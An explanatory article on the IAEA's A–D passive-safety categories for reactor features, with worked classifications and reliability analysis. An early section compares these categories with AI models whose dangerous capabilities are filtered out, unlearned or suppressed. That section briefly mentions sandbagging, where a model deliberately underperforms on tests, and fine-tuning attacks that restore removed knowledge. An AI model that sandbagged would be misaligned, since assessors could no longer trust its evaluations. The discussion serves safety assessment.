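# IAEA categories of passive safety and the grading of designed AI inability

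## Reactor safety features and missing AI capabilities

Passive safety is an approach to nuclear reactor design in which a safety feature works without power, signals or forces from outside. A simple example is a tank of water that drains into the reactor by gravity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, sorts passive features into four categories in *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (IAEA-TECDOC-626, 1991). The categories range from A, the most self-contained, to D, in which an outside signal may start the process.

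In what looks like a comparable approach, some AI developers now build models that lack a dangerous ability by design, for instance by keeping the relevant texts out of the training data. Anyone judging whether such a model is safe to release needs to know how firmly the ability is missing. The 1991 document covers only reactors, so applying its scale to AI models would be an analogy, and testing that analogy requires some vocabulary from both fields.

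### Decay heat and the systems that remove it

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its operators end the chain reaction, because the fragments left by splitting uranium and plutonium atoms are radioactive and continue to decay. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Decay Heat* (1992), a chapter of a training handbook, puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's earlier power at the moment of shutdown, about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day. A reactor that ran at 1,000 megawatts therefore still produces about 70 megawatts of heat at shutdown and about 10 a day later. The decline is much slower after that, and the heat remains significant for weeks or even months. If nothing carries it away, the core heats up until the fuel melts, as some of the fuel did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

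A reactor therefore still needs cooling after it is switched off. Cooling is one of its safety functions, which the IAEA's nuclear safety glossary defines as specific purposes that a plant must accomplish to prevent or limit radiological harm. The glossary reduces them to three: controlling the chain reaction, cooling the radioactive material and confining it.

A plant can perform the same safety function in different ways. An electric pump is an active component because it depends on an outside power supply. In a station blackout, a plant loses the grid, its own generator and its standby supply of alternating current. Pumps that run on alternating current stop, and battery-powered equipment runs only until the batteries are drained. Water in a raised tank can fall without power, but it needs an open valve. How passive the system is depends partly on whether a drop in pressure inside the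 pipe opens that valve unaided or an electronic signal has to do it. According to the IAEA, any such device needs a signal or a change in conditions to set it off, a force to move it, and the means to keep going. A passive device supplies all of these itself.

Designers can also eliminate a hazard altogether, which the IAEA calls an inherent safety characteristic. A plant with no combustible materials cannot catch fire, whatever else goes wrong, so its safety does not depend on fire protection working. Decay heat is harder to eliminate. The IAEA judged that designers apparently cannot remove every inherent hazard from a power reactor of practical size, so they must rely on systems that could in principle fail.

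### How a language model gets its abilities, and who can change them

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which control the strength of the connections between simple processing units and together determine what text the model produces in response to an input. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing knowledge into them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this process. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the pretrained model further on a smaller set of data, for example to make it better at reading radiological images or to make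 it decline certain requests. The developer usually also adds other software around the model, such as a classifier that screens inputs and outputs for forbidden content.

Some developers then publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model. Anyone with suitable hardware can download it, run it without the developer's classifier and fine-tune it for their own purposes. Bengio and colleagues say such releases benefit research and users with little money, but stress that a release is irreversible because no one can recall the copies. After release, an open-weight model can keep only the safeguards built into its weights, which users can change.

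### Absent, removed and suppressed capabilities

A developer might want a model that is good at biology in general but doesn't help anyone make a virus more dangerous. Virology knowledge is a realistic case, and Bengio and colleagues use it to illustrate how a particular kind of training text can contribute to a harmful ability. The developer has roughly three options.

A developer can take virology papers out of the training data before pretraining, which is known as data filtering. If this works, the model never acquires the knowledge, and the capability is absent. The developer can instead train on everything and then remove the capability, either by changing the weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge (unlearning) or by deleting the part of the model that holds it. A third option is to suppress the capability by leaving the knowledge in the model and blocking its use,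 either by fine-tuning the model to refuse virology questions or by having a classifier intercept them. A capability is also suppressed when the model performs below its real ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

The definitions above are hardest to apply to unlearning. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes between methods that aim to eliminate the influence of chosen training data on the weights and methods that act on a trained model's output, and warns that treating the two as interchangeable leads to confusion about what unlearning can achieve. (Its "removal" methods typically act on the data before training, so they overlap with what the definitions above call absence.) *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, proposes a strict standard under which an unlearned model is compared with the model the developer would have obtained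 by training on everything except the material to be forgotten. A refusal does not meet this standard, because there would be no particular reason to expect a stock refusal from a model that had never been trained on the virology papers. Such a model might answer a question in part, draw on other training data, or get the answer wrong.

Under that standard, assessors judge removal by comparing it with absence. The standard also exposes a weakness in absence, because information from a deleted paper may survive in many documents that the developer kept. An assessor therefore has to check that the capability is missing, even when the texts have been taken out.

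Few unlearning methods offer a strict guarantee of removal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, reports that true removal often requires modifying every weight in the model, which is hard to do at scale and may make the model less useful. Even then, complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee, and the survey presents suppression as more pragmatic. Researchers also use the term loosely. Bengio and colleagues describe unlearning as a way to suppress harmful capabilities and, in the next sentence, as a way to remove them. If a model's documentation says that virology knowledge was "unlearned", it may therefore mean that the knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

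### Safety cases and the inability argument

Such distinctions would matter in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event below some figure, and a scope, the conditions under which the argument holds. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, and the IAEA's glossary has an entry for the term. Critics object that safety cases can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

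*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer might use in a safety case into four types, illustrated with a diamond and a robber. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible security chief vouches for the diamond (deference). In an inability argument, the developer claims that its AI systems are too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting, "even if they were open-sourced and all restrictions were removed".

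The argument begins with a red team, a group whose task is to think like an attacker, listing the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restrained them. Testing directly whether a model can help to build a biological weapon would be dangerous, so the team devises harmless proxy tasks, such as answering questions about the subject, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies either. The developer must then show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on human demonstrations of how to do them. The argument also depends on the claims that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has, that the system will keep failing the tasks as it learns or as people modify it, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

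Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that these supporting claims are hard to establish. Fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability because the demonstrations are too few or too uniform, because the optimisation goes wrong, or because a sufficiently advanced system resists the training. They therefore want a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the system also fails much easier versions of the task.

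Another difficulty with the fine-tuning condition, and an important one for missing capabilities, is that fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knows. If a short course of training makes a model good at virology, the model probably had the knowledge already. But almost any capable model could learn virology from scratch with enough texts and computation, so hardly any inability argument would pass a test that allowed unlimited retraining. Clymer and colleagues write of checking whether systems can be "quickly fine-tuned" to perform the tasks, but it is not obvious how much training counts as quick. The illustrative safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch is more specific. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for additional training with over 10% of the computation used in pretraining. Beyond that buffer,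 the developer has to write a new case.

Inability arguments used to be easy to make. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that evaluations strongly suggested existing systems could not develop biological weapons autonomously. They also predicted that the argument would weaken as systems became more capable, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. The prediction has held up. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. A developer who wants to argue from inability now has to engineer the inability by building a generally capable model that lacks knowledge of one subject.

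### Three models with the same score

Suppose an assessor tests three open-weight models for dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and dual-use virology is one of the six topics. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%, and none of the models does better. Their scores don't distinguish them, although the first model's developer filtered virology out of the pretraining data, the second's applied an unlearning method, and the third model was fine-tuned to avoid giving correct answers on the subject.

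The models differ when someone tries to restore the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, had consistently undone existing techniques for making open-weight models resist tampering. Their own models of 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on filtered data, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The assessor's filtered model may thus resist fine-tuning for far longer than the one with refusal training. The unlearned model's resistance could be almost anywhere between the two, depending on how the unlearning changed its weights.

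Even the best of these results gives only a lower bound on resistance, tested over a limited range. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 550 billion tokens, and the attack used about 0.05% as much text. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the 10% buffer in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues would correspond to an attack nearly 200 times larger. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool, which filtering before pretraining cannot prevent.

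An assessor could describe at length what keeps a capability missing from each AI model. A grade would be shorter and would make models comparable, provided it recorded what the capability's absence depends on. The IAEA's passive safety scale is a natural candidate because it grades a cooling system by what the system relies on and leaves test results to a separate assessment. The IAEA also wanted descriptions that anyone who understands a component can apply quickly, without computer modelling.

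The comparison is open to doubt because people may work to restore a missing AI capability, whereas the gravity that drains a reactor's water tank does not depend on what anyone wants. The IAEA did mention wilful human interference among the things that can defeat a passive device, but its categories describe what a device needs in order to work and do not measure how well it withstands sabotage. It is not yet settled whether a similar scale can grade absent, removed and suppressed capabilities, or how useful such a grade would be against a determined opponent.

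## How to place a reactor safety feature in category A, B, C or D

The IAEA's 1991 document gives definitions, criteria and examples, but no step-by-step procedure. An assessor can build one by asking, in order, whether the design has eliminated the hazard, what the safety feature needs from outside, and what moves when the feature works. It helps to first write down which equipment is being assessed and which safety function it performs, because a tank of emergency cooling water has one category as a container and another when the assessor includes the valve that releases the water.

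### Rule out an eliminated hazard

The IAEA lists several hazards inherent in power reactors: radioactive fission products and their decay heat, the potential for a sudden surge in power, and the energy that high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions can release. If the choice of materials or the basic design concept eliminates one of these hazards, the plant has an inherent safety characteristic and the assessor does not need to assign a category. Categories A to D apply only to engineered features, which manage a hazard that is still present.

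According to the IAEA, a hazard is eliminated only if no change of any kind, inside or outside the plant, can lead to an unsafe condition, so a very low calculated probability of failure is not enough. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Survey on the Regulatory Practice to Assess Passive Safety Systems* (2019), which compares the rules of nine countries, the British regulator likewise notes that a passive system is not necessarily inherently safe. Inherent safety is the higher standard, it says, because a designer has to demonstrate that the harm is physically impossible.

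A claim that something is inherently safe must also name the hazard, because a plant that cannot catch fire can still overheat. The IAEA therefore advises against calling a whole plant or reactor "inherently safe" without qualification.

Category A, the top of the scale, is for features that do their job without a signal, outside power or motion. Such a feature can still fail, and it differs from inherent safety, which requires the hazard itself to be absent. The IAEA's examples of category A begin with physical barriers against the release of fission products, such as fuel cladding, the sealed metal tubes that hold the fuel. Cladding is needed only because the fission products are there, and it can corrode, crack or melt.

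### Trace the signal, the force and the means to continue

If the hazard remains, the assessor identifies the source of each of the three things any device needs to reach a safe state: the signal, the force and the means to keep working. If all three come from within, the feature is passive and belongs in category A, B or C. If only the signal comes from outside, the feature may belong in D. A feature that depends on outside power or force is active and belongs in none of the four categories.

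The hard part is deciding what counts as "outside". The IAEA treats a force as internal if the reactor's own process exerts it directly. In a spring-loaded relief valve, rising steam pressure pushes the valve open against its spring, so the pressure is both the signal and the force. If a gauge measures the pressure and a control circuit opens the valve instead, the same rise in pressure starts the action, but the valve depends on an outside signal.

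Structures are exempt from this part of the test. A wall that shields the reactor from an earthquake or an impact has only one state, so the assessor can go straight to asking whether anything moves.

The IAEA did not set how long a passive feature must keep working. It uses a separate term, "grace period", for the time during which a plant performs a safety function without any action by its staff. An assessor should therefore state the period that a classification covers. *Consolidation of SECY-94-084 and SECY-95-132* (Crutchfield, 1995), a policy memorandum of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an industry requirement that passive systems work for 72 hours without operators or off-site help. After that, active equipment such as pumps may have to refill the water pools, so a cooling system can be passive for only the first three days.

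### Separate A, B and C by what moves

Once the assessor has established that a feature needs nothing from outside, only motion separates the three highest categories.

A category A feature has no moving mechanical parts and no moving working fluid, meaning a liquid or gas that must move for the feature to function. Unavoidable changes of shape, such as thermal expansion, do not count as motion. Besides cladding, the IAEA places in this category the vessel and pipes that contain the coolant, buildings hardened against earthquakes and other external events, and the static parts of larger passive systems, such as tanks, tubes and supports. Cooling a core after the chain reaction has stopped also qualifies if heat passes from the fuel to the structures around it by radiation and conduction alone.

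A category B feature has a moving fluid but no moving mechanical parts. The fluid must move only because of the temperatures and pressures that arise when the safety function begins to operate. Natural circulation is the standard case. Water heated by the core becomes less dense and rises to a heat exchanger in a pool, where it cools, becomes denser and sinks back. Air can cool a containment building in a similar way by rising along its walls and leaving through a stack.

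A less obvious example of category B is a pool of borated water, which can stop a chain reaction because boron absorbs neutrons. The pool lies outside the reactor's pressure boundary but has an open connection to the reactor. In normal operation, balanced pressures keep the pool water out. If an upset disturbs that balance, the water flows in without any valve opening, shutting down the reactor and cooling it.

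Category C allows mechanical parts to move, with or without a moving fluid, as long as imbalances within the system or forces exerted directly by the process drive them. Typical parts are relief valves and one-way check valves. The IAEA also includes systems that vent a containment building through a filter after excess pressure bursts a thin plate called a rupture disk. Trip mechanisms qualify if temperature, pressure or liquid level sets them off directly.

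### Apply the extra conditions for D

The IAEA calls category D "passive execution/active initiation". An external signal may start the process, which must then run by the methods of categories A to C. Without further limits, almost any system with a switch could qualify, so the IAEA lists conditions that the initiation must generally meet.

The starting energy must come from a store, such as a battery, compressed gas or water in a raised tank. Ordinary alternating current from rotating machinery does not qualify, so the grid and emergency diesel generators are both excluded. The IAEA accepts a dedicated battery because it counts as an internal source and the usual external causes of power loss do not affect it.

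The only active components allowed are controls, instruments and valves, so a system that needs a pump does not qualify. A valve that starts the system must perform a single action using stored energy, so it can open and stay open but cannot keep adjusting the flow. Nuclear Street's *safety system* page describes such valves in the AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor. They use battery power to move once to their safe position when they receive a signal, and they also move there if power fails.

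Finally, a category D system has to start automatically. A system that an operator starts by pressing a button does not qualify, however passive it is afterwards.

The IAEA's examples of category D include emergency cooling systems in which gravity or compressed nitrogen drives the water and battery-powered valves release it. Valves that break open on demand may also qualify, if there is a suitable way to prove that their actuators work. Control rods that fall into the core by gravity are in category D because an electronic trip system triggers their release. A latch that released the rods when it became too hot, with no circuit involved, would fit category C.

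| Category | Input from outside | Moving mechanical parts | Moving working fluid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No | No | Fuel cladding |
| B | None | No | Yes | Natural circulation through a heat exchanger in a pool |
| C | None | Yes | With or without | Accumulator with a check valve |
| D | A starting signal, with stored energy to act on it | Allowed | Allowed | Gravity-driven cooling behind a battery-powered valve |

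### Find the least passive part that the system needs

Most safety systems combine parts that would fall into different categories on their own. The IAEA places a system in the higher categories only when all the components it needs for safety are passive. In practice, a system therefore takes the category of its least passive necessary component. The IAEA's examples fit this reading. It lists an accumulator, a pressurized tank of emergency cooling water, as a static component in category A, but places accumulators whose discharge lines contain check valves in category C.

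Under the same rule, the raised water tank system is in category C if a change in pressure opens the valve unaided, and in category D if an electronic signal opens it using a battery, even though the tank, pipe and water are the same in both cases.

Only the components a safety feature needs in order to work count towards its category. A thermometer that informs the operators does not lower the category of a cooling loop that would run without it. Valves can be harder to judge, but the assessor can imagine the valve stuck in its normal position. If water would still reach the core, the assessor can treat the valve as a piece of pipe. Crutchfield notes a similar allowance in US practice, where designers may treat a motor-operated valve as a passive component if its power source is locked out.

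Parallel paths are harder to classify. If water can reach the core through either a check valve or a battery-powered valve, and one path is enough, then neither valve is strictly necessary. The IAEA gives no rule for this arrangement. The clearest solution is probably to classify each path separately and say that either can perform the function alone.

### Three worked classifications

**Fuel cladding** is in category A. Its function is to confine fission products. It is not an inherent safety characteristic, because the design has not eliminated those products. The cladding is a structure that confines them without changing state, so it needs no signal or force, and it has no moving parts. Confinement also does not depend on a moving fluid. Coolant flows past the outside of the cladding, but that flow removes heat, which is a different safety function.

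The cladding's category A classification applies only to the cladding as a barrier, not to the system that cools it. Cladding lasts only as long as it is kept cool, and the cooling system may be in category D or fully active.

Pressurised-water reactors use accumulators with check valves to replace coolant after a pipe breaks. Each accumulator is a tank of borated water under compressed nitrogen, kept at a lower pressure than the reactor's normal operating pressure. This difference holds the check valve shut. When a large break lets coolant escape, the reactor's pressure falls below the tank's, the valve opens, and the nitrogen pushes the water into the reactor.

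The hazard, decay heat, is still present. The drop in pressure is the signal, and the compressed nitrogen supplies the force, expanding until the tank has discharged its water. None of this comes from outside, so the system is in category A, B or C. The moving water rules out A, and the moving disc inside the check valve rules out B, so the system belongs in category C.

**An isolation condenser with a battery-powered valve.** Some boiling-water reactors have an isolation condenser to remove decay heat when the reactor is cut off from its turbine. Steam rises from the reactor into tubes in a pool of water, condenses there and runs back down by gravity. During normal operation, a closed valve in the return pipe keeps the tubes full of water. When the valve opens, the water drains, steam fills the tubes and circulation begins.

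If the valve were always open, this would be a category B system, because gravity and differences in density drive the flow for as long as the pool has enough water. But the valve has to open on a signal from instruments that detect, for example, high pressure in the reactor. It runs on energy stored in a battery, moves once, and needs no operator, so the system belongs in category D. If the valve ran on alternating current from a generator, or if an operator had to open it, the system would be outside the scale.

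A safety feature is harder to classify if it relies on a valve that opens when its power fails. According to GE Vernova's *ESBWR Passive Safety*, a description of the company's boiling-water design, the isolation condenser starts automatically if battery power is lost, while several of the plant's other passive systems need that power to start. D is a better classification for the condenser than C because it still needs a signal to start while the batteries work, even though it needs no outside input when they fail. The IAEA has a separate term for this behaviour, calling a component fail-safe with respect to a particular failure if that failure leads directly to a safe condition. The condenser is fail-safe against the loss of battery power, but it may not be against a jammed valve.

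### How the IAEA settled on these criteria

In the 1980s the nuclear industry used "passive" and "inherently safe" widely, generally without defining them and sometimes in conflicting senses. The IAEA addressed this at a technical committee meeting in Västerås, Sweden, in May and June 1988, where participants wrote a first draft. Consultants expanded it in Vienna that October. The IAEA then sent the draft to specialists in other kinds of reactor, including liquid-metal, gas-cooled and fusion designs, and the consultants revised it in December 1990. They could not adopt every suggestion, partly because some contradicted one another.

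To define inherent safety, the consultants drew on the work of Trevor Kletz, a British specialist in chemical plant safety. They strongly recommended his *Cheaper, Safer Plants* (1985), although Kletz never explicitly defined the term, and they presented their definition as a concise application of his ideas to nuclear plants. The emphasis differs, however, because the subtitle of Kletz's book refers to "inherently safer" plants, which compares designs, while the IAEA's term is absolute, since a design either eliminates a hazard or does not. The consultants also pointed out that the idea was not new to their field, as a 1961 evaluation of the *Savannah*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship, had described its reactor's inherent safety features in the same sense.

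Defining "passive" was harder. The Västerås draft used the criterion "no moving parts", with a footnote listing possible exceptions such as rupture disks, check valves, safety valves and some solid-state electronics. The consultants agreed that a rupture disk should count as passive even though part of it moves. Some rejected check valves, mainly because they suspected the valves were not reliable enough.

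That objection rested on a confusion between passivity and reliability. A badly made passive component can be less reliable than a well-made active one, because reliability also depends on materials, manufacture and maintenance. The consultants came to think that the definition should rest on how a component operates, and they replaced "no moving parts" with "no external inputs". The new criterion also needed no list of exceptions.

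The consultants kept part of the rejected idea when they discussed whole systems. They defined degrees of passivity and made moving parts the boundary between categories B and C. They therefore accepted check valves as passive but placed them in category C, below the category B systems in which only fluid moves.

### Why the criteria need no calculation

The IAEA describes passive and inherent safety qualitatively. It decided against quantitative criteria, such as a maximum probability of failure, because an engineer can show that a design meets one only through analysis, assumptions and computer programs. The result then depends on the details and uncertainties of the method. Two competent analysts using different failure data might classify the same valve differently, whereas with a qualitative description they need only agree on how the valve works.

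The IAEA also wanted its terms to match ordinary usage. People have everyday experience of accidents with cars, aircraft and fires, and a technical definition of "inherently safe" that contradicted their understanding of the words would mislead them. The IAEA therefore required each description to pass a "sanity test", which it would fail if it led to ridiculous results. It gave the example of a definition that would have let someone call Three Mile Island or Chernobyl inherently safe, based only on what was known before the accidents there.

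The test is informative because it uses only information available before the accident. Afterwards, anyone can see that a plant was not inherently safe. A definition based on calculated risk might have classed a plant as inherently safe if its analysts had overlooked the sequence of events that caused the accident. A definition based on eliminating the hazard would have excluded both plants without any such analysis, because both contained large amounts of fission products that produced decay heat.

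Because the scheme is this simple, a feature's category gives little information about its performance. The IAEA cautioned that passivity is not the same as reliability and that a lower category is not necessarily less desirable.

### Check valves in national rules

The 1991 scheme did not end the argument about check valves, partly because regulators treat "active" and "passive" components differently. Under the single failure criterion, a designer must show that a safety system still works after any one of its components fails. Crutchfield explains that NRC staff had usually not required designers to assume a passive failure in a fluid system in addition to the event that started the accident. If a valve was called passive, the designer could therefore be excused from providing a backup for it.

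An American industry standard classified a check valve's failure to move as an active failure, while a 1977 NRC staff paper classified it as a passive one. Another IAEA publication reported that member states also differed on this. It concluded that check valves tested about once a year have failure rates closer to those of active components (3 to 30 per million hours) than to those of passive components (0.001 to 0.01 per million hours).

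The question became more pressing with the new passive plants, because water that flows only by gravity may not be able to force open a stuck check valve, whereas a pump in an older plant can build up enough pressure to do so. The NRC staff proposed to treat check valves in passive safety systems as active components when applying the single failure criterion, unless the designer could show that a particular valve was about as reliable as a passive component. The staff gave accumulator check valves as a possible exemption, because the falling pressure in the reactor eventually creates a large force to open them. The Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, objected that properly designed check valves would be extremely reliable, although it had earlier endorsed the standard that classed them as active. The commissioners approved the staff's position.

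If the exemption is refused, a US designer has to treat a valve in the worked example's accumulator as active. The accumulator can still be in category C on the IAEA's scale, because the category describes how the valve operates and the NRC's rule concerns which failures a designer has to plan for.

National definitions vary too. The Nuclear Energy Agency's survey found that some countries consider moving parts a feature of active systems only. In Germany, a self-acting part such as a check valve is passive only if it stays in the same position while it performs its function. Hungary requires passive components to work without moving parts or changes of shape. Russian rules allow passive elements to have moving parts, and define a passive system by its independence from other active systems. The United States has no official definition of a passive safety system. A document that calls a valve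 "passive" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the definition used.

Even the IAEA has not been consistent. The *STE Technical dictionary*, a list of terms approved by the reactor company Valar Atomics, includes an entry from the IAEA's 2016 safety glossary that says a passive component has no moving part. The consultants had rejected essentially the same criterion more than 25 years earlier.

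### What changed in the IAEA's 2023 terms

The 1991 categories remain in use. The IAEA's *Terms for Describing Advanced Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2023, calls the 1991 document the most common reference for classifying passive components and systems. It repeats the advice against describing a whole plant as inherently safe without qualification and keeps the principle that anyone who understands a design should be able to apply the terms quickly. It also recommends using the phrase "passive safety feature" only with specific examples of passive systems or components.

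The definitions differ in places. Under the 2023 definition, a passive component must work without external inputs, which include actuation, mechanical movement and a power supply. It seems most natural to read this as excluding only movement that comes from outside, though an assessor could also take it to exclude every component that moves. On the narrower reading, the accumulator stays in category C, because the disc of a check valve is moved by the fluid in its own pipe.

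In 2023 the IAEA defined a passive system as one that starts "automatically or manually", but the conditions for category D exclude a manual start. The mismatch may exist because the new definition draws on the agency's 1997 list of reactor terms and its safety glossary. Safety terms were not the main subject of the 2023 publication, and it does not revise the four categories.

An isolation condenser whose valve opens only when an operator presses a button can count as a passive system under the 2023 definition, but it has no category on the 1991 scale. An assessor should record both results and name the person who must act, because the label "passive" alone doesn't show that the system depends on someone.

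## What a passivity category leaves the assessor to prove

An assessor who has placed a cooling loop in category B knows that it needs no signal, outside power or moving parts, but the IAEA warned against inferring from the category that the loop will remove enough heat. It wrote that passivity does not mean that a feature is reliable or available when needed, and still less that it is adequate for its task. The IAEA required justification for the superior performance that the word "passive" suggests. It wanted evaluators to consider how the feature performs over time and under adverse conditions, how well it resists corrosion and slow deformation, and how to test it.

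Either a passive or an active design can be the better one. A passive feature cannot fail because the grid goes down or an operator forgets to act, but it can still break or be sabotaged. Active systems with variable controls let operators perform a safety function much more precisely, which the IAEA thought particularly desirable while managing an accident. Operators can speed up a pump if the core is hotter than expected, or slow it down if the reactor is cooling too fast. They cannot make either adjustment with a category D valve that opens once and stays open.

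A lower category is therefore not a worse mark. It shows only that the designer has applied the passive principle less far.

### How a cooling loop can fail with nothing broken

Natural circulation can slow or stop even when every pipe and valve is intact. In *Comparative Assessment of Passive and Active Systems for the Development of Advanced Reactors*, the reliability engineer Luciano Burgazzi (2016) calls this a functional failure, meaning that the system misses its target because conditions differ from those the designer expected.

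Loops of this kind are vulnerable because the force that drives them, which comes from a slight difference in density, is weak. Burgazzi, Fiorini and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Assessment of Passive Safety Systems*, give the driving pressure as approximately

Δp = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) g L

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the densities of the coolant as it enters and leaves the heated channel, g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the channel's length. As an illustration, water has a density of about 988 kilograms per cubic metre at 50°C and 958 at 100°C. Over a height of 10 metres, that difference produces about 2,900 pascals, or 3% of atmospheric pressure. A pump that can lift water 100 metres produces more than 300 times as much. The pump's designer can almost ignore small changes in friction, but in a natural circulation loop friction is about as large as the driving force.

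To see how much friction matters, Burgazzi and colleagues set the driving pressure equal to the pressure lost to friction in a round pipe. If the flow is smooth, the average speed of the water is

u = (ρ₁ − ρ₂) g D² / 32μ

where D is the pipe's diameter and μ is the water's viscosity, its resistance to flowing. The heat that the loop carries away is proportional to this speed, to the pipe's cross-section and to the temperature rise along the channel. The formula leaves out turbulence and losses at bends and inlets, so it is only a rough guide, but it helps to explain three ways in which a loop can fail.

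Fouling is the simplest case. Corrosion and deposits narrow the tubes, and because the flow's speed and cross-section each depend on the square of the diameter, heat removal depends on its fourth power. A layer that narrowed every tube by 10% would cut heat removal by about a third. The fuel cladding would then get hotter, and if it passed its temperature limit, the system would have failed without any component breaking. Deposits on a heat exchanger also act as insulation, which reduces heat removal further.

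Gas can also stop the flow. In an isolation condenser, gases that do not condense, such as nitrogen and hydrogen, can accumulate in the tubes and block the steam. In a loop that contains only liquid, gas can form a plug. The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) discusses both cases in *Regulatory Aspects of Passive Systems* (2018) and suggests that vents driven by a pressure difference may solve the problem. It adds that some active systems have the same problem because they also rely on natural circulation through part of the plant.

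Finally, as the loop cools the reactor, the temperature difference between the hot and cold sides shrinks, and so does the density difference that drives the flow. The heat removed depends on both, so halving the temperature difference cuts heat removal to roughly a quarter. This may be harmless, because decay heat is falling too. But good performance in the first hour does not prove that the loop will be adequate on the third day, when the pool that receives the heat may also be warmer.

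Active systems face many of the same disturbances. Burgazzi points out in the 2007 conference paper *Application of the Stress-Strength Interference Model* that these are easy to compensate for by changing the active component's operating point, for instance by running a pump faster.

### Comparing capacity with load

To estimate the chance of a functional failure, Burgazzi borrows a method from structural engineering, where a beam fails if the load on it exceeds its strength. For a cooling system, the load can be the heat it has to remove and the capacity the heat it is able to remove. Neither is known exactly, so the analyst gives each a probability distribution. Then

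failure probability = P(capacity < load)

If both quantities are independent and normally distributed, the analyst can calculate this from a safety margin M:

M = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(variance of capacity + variance of load)

The failure probability is Φ(−M), the share of a standard normal distribution that lies more than M standard deviations below its mean.

An illustrative system has to remove 10 megawatts of heat on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and can remove 12 megawatts on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The margin is 2 / √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.79 standard deviations, which gives a failure probability of about 3.7% per demand, even though the system's average capacity is 20% more than the average load.

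Assume the system also has a starting valve that fails once in 1,000 demands. Functional failure is then about 37 times as likely as valve failure, and the chance of at least one of them is about 3.8% if they are independent. Making the valve ten times more reliable would barely change that total. An assessor who counted only broken parts would report a failure probability of 0.1%.

A larger heat exchanger would help much more. Raising the mean capacity to 14 megawatts reduces the functional failure probability to about 0.02%. Halving the standard deviation reduces it to about 0.2% without changing the equipment, but this is only possible if the spread comes from limited knowledge, for example of how well steam condenses in a particular tube. Burgazzi separates this kind of uncertainty from random variation in the plant. Experiments can reduce only the first kind.

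Burgazzi's 2007 paper applies the method to an isolation condenser, using water flow through the loop in place of heat. The nominal flow is 20 kilograms per second, and the condenser fails if the flow drops below a threshold of about 16. If the flow and the threshold each have a standard deviation of 2, the average flow must be at least 22.6 kilograms per second to keep the failure probability to 1%, and 26.5 to keep it to 0.01%.

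These figures leave out the upper limit in the paper's failure criterion, 24 kilograms per second, which Burgazzi largely sets aside because nearly all the failure modes reduce the flow. If both limits count, a condenser that averages exactly 20 would fall outside them about 16% of the time. Raising the average flow would make low-flow failures rarer but high-flow failures more common, so the designer would have to reduce the uncertainty instead. The numbers are generic and the model is deliberately simple, but the example shows that extra capacity is not always a remedy.

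The method's main weakness is its inputs. Operating data on natural circulation in accidents are scarce, so the distributions come largely from expert judgement. Burgazzi chose normal distributions because they are easy to handle, and thought lognormal ones might also be reasonable. The choice matters most for rare failures, which lie in the tails of the distributions. He also treated the failure modes as independent, although a single cause, such as corrosion, can produce both leaks and deposits. A result of 3.7% is therefore useful for identifying what dominates the risk, but is not reliable to the decimal place. An assessor can assign a category letter without any calculation, but needs either a calculation of this kind or tests that cover the same conditions to show that the system is adequate.

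### Are passive systems more reliable than active ones?

Few published studies directly compare active and passive safety systems. The most relevant to the IAEA's scale is a 1994 paper by Buchner and Fabian, which compared active heat removal systems with category D systems, which need a valve to open before they start. According to Burgazzi's summary, both designs could achieve a high level of safety. The passive system was extremely reliable once started, while the active one needed its components to keep running. But the passive system still depended on its valve, so its overall reliability could not be overwhelmingly better.

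Oh and Golay (2008), in *Methods for Comparative Assessment of Active and Passive Safety Systems*, went further and included functional failure. They compared an active and a passive system for removing decay heat from a pressurised-water reactor and found that the active one could be more reliable. The passive system's designers had optimised it for cost, so it could remove much less heat and was more likely to suffer functional failure. They also argued that the active system might be cheaper over the plant's life, because its owner could increase its capacity if it proved too weak. Their result depends on the two designs they compared, and a passive system with a larger heat exchanger might have done better.

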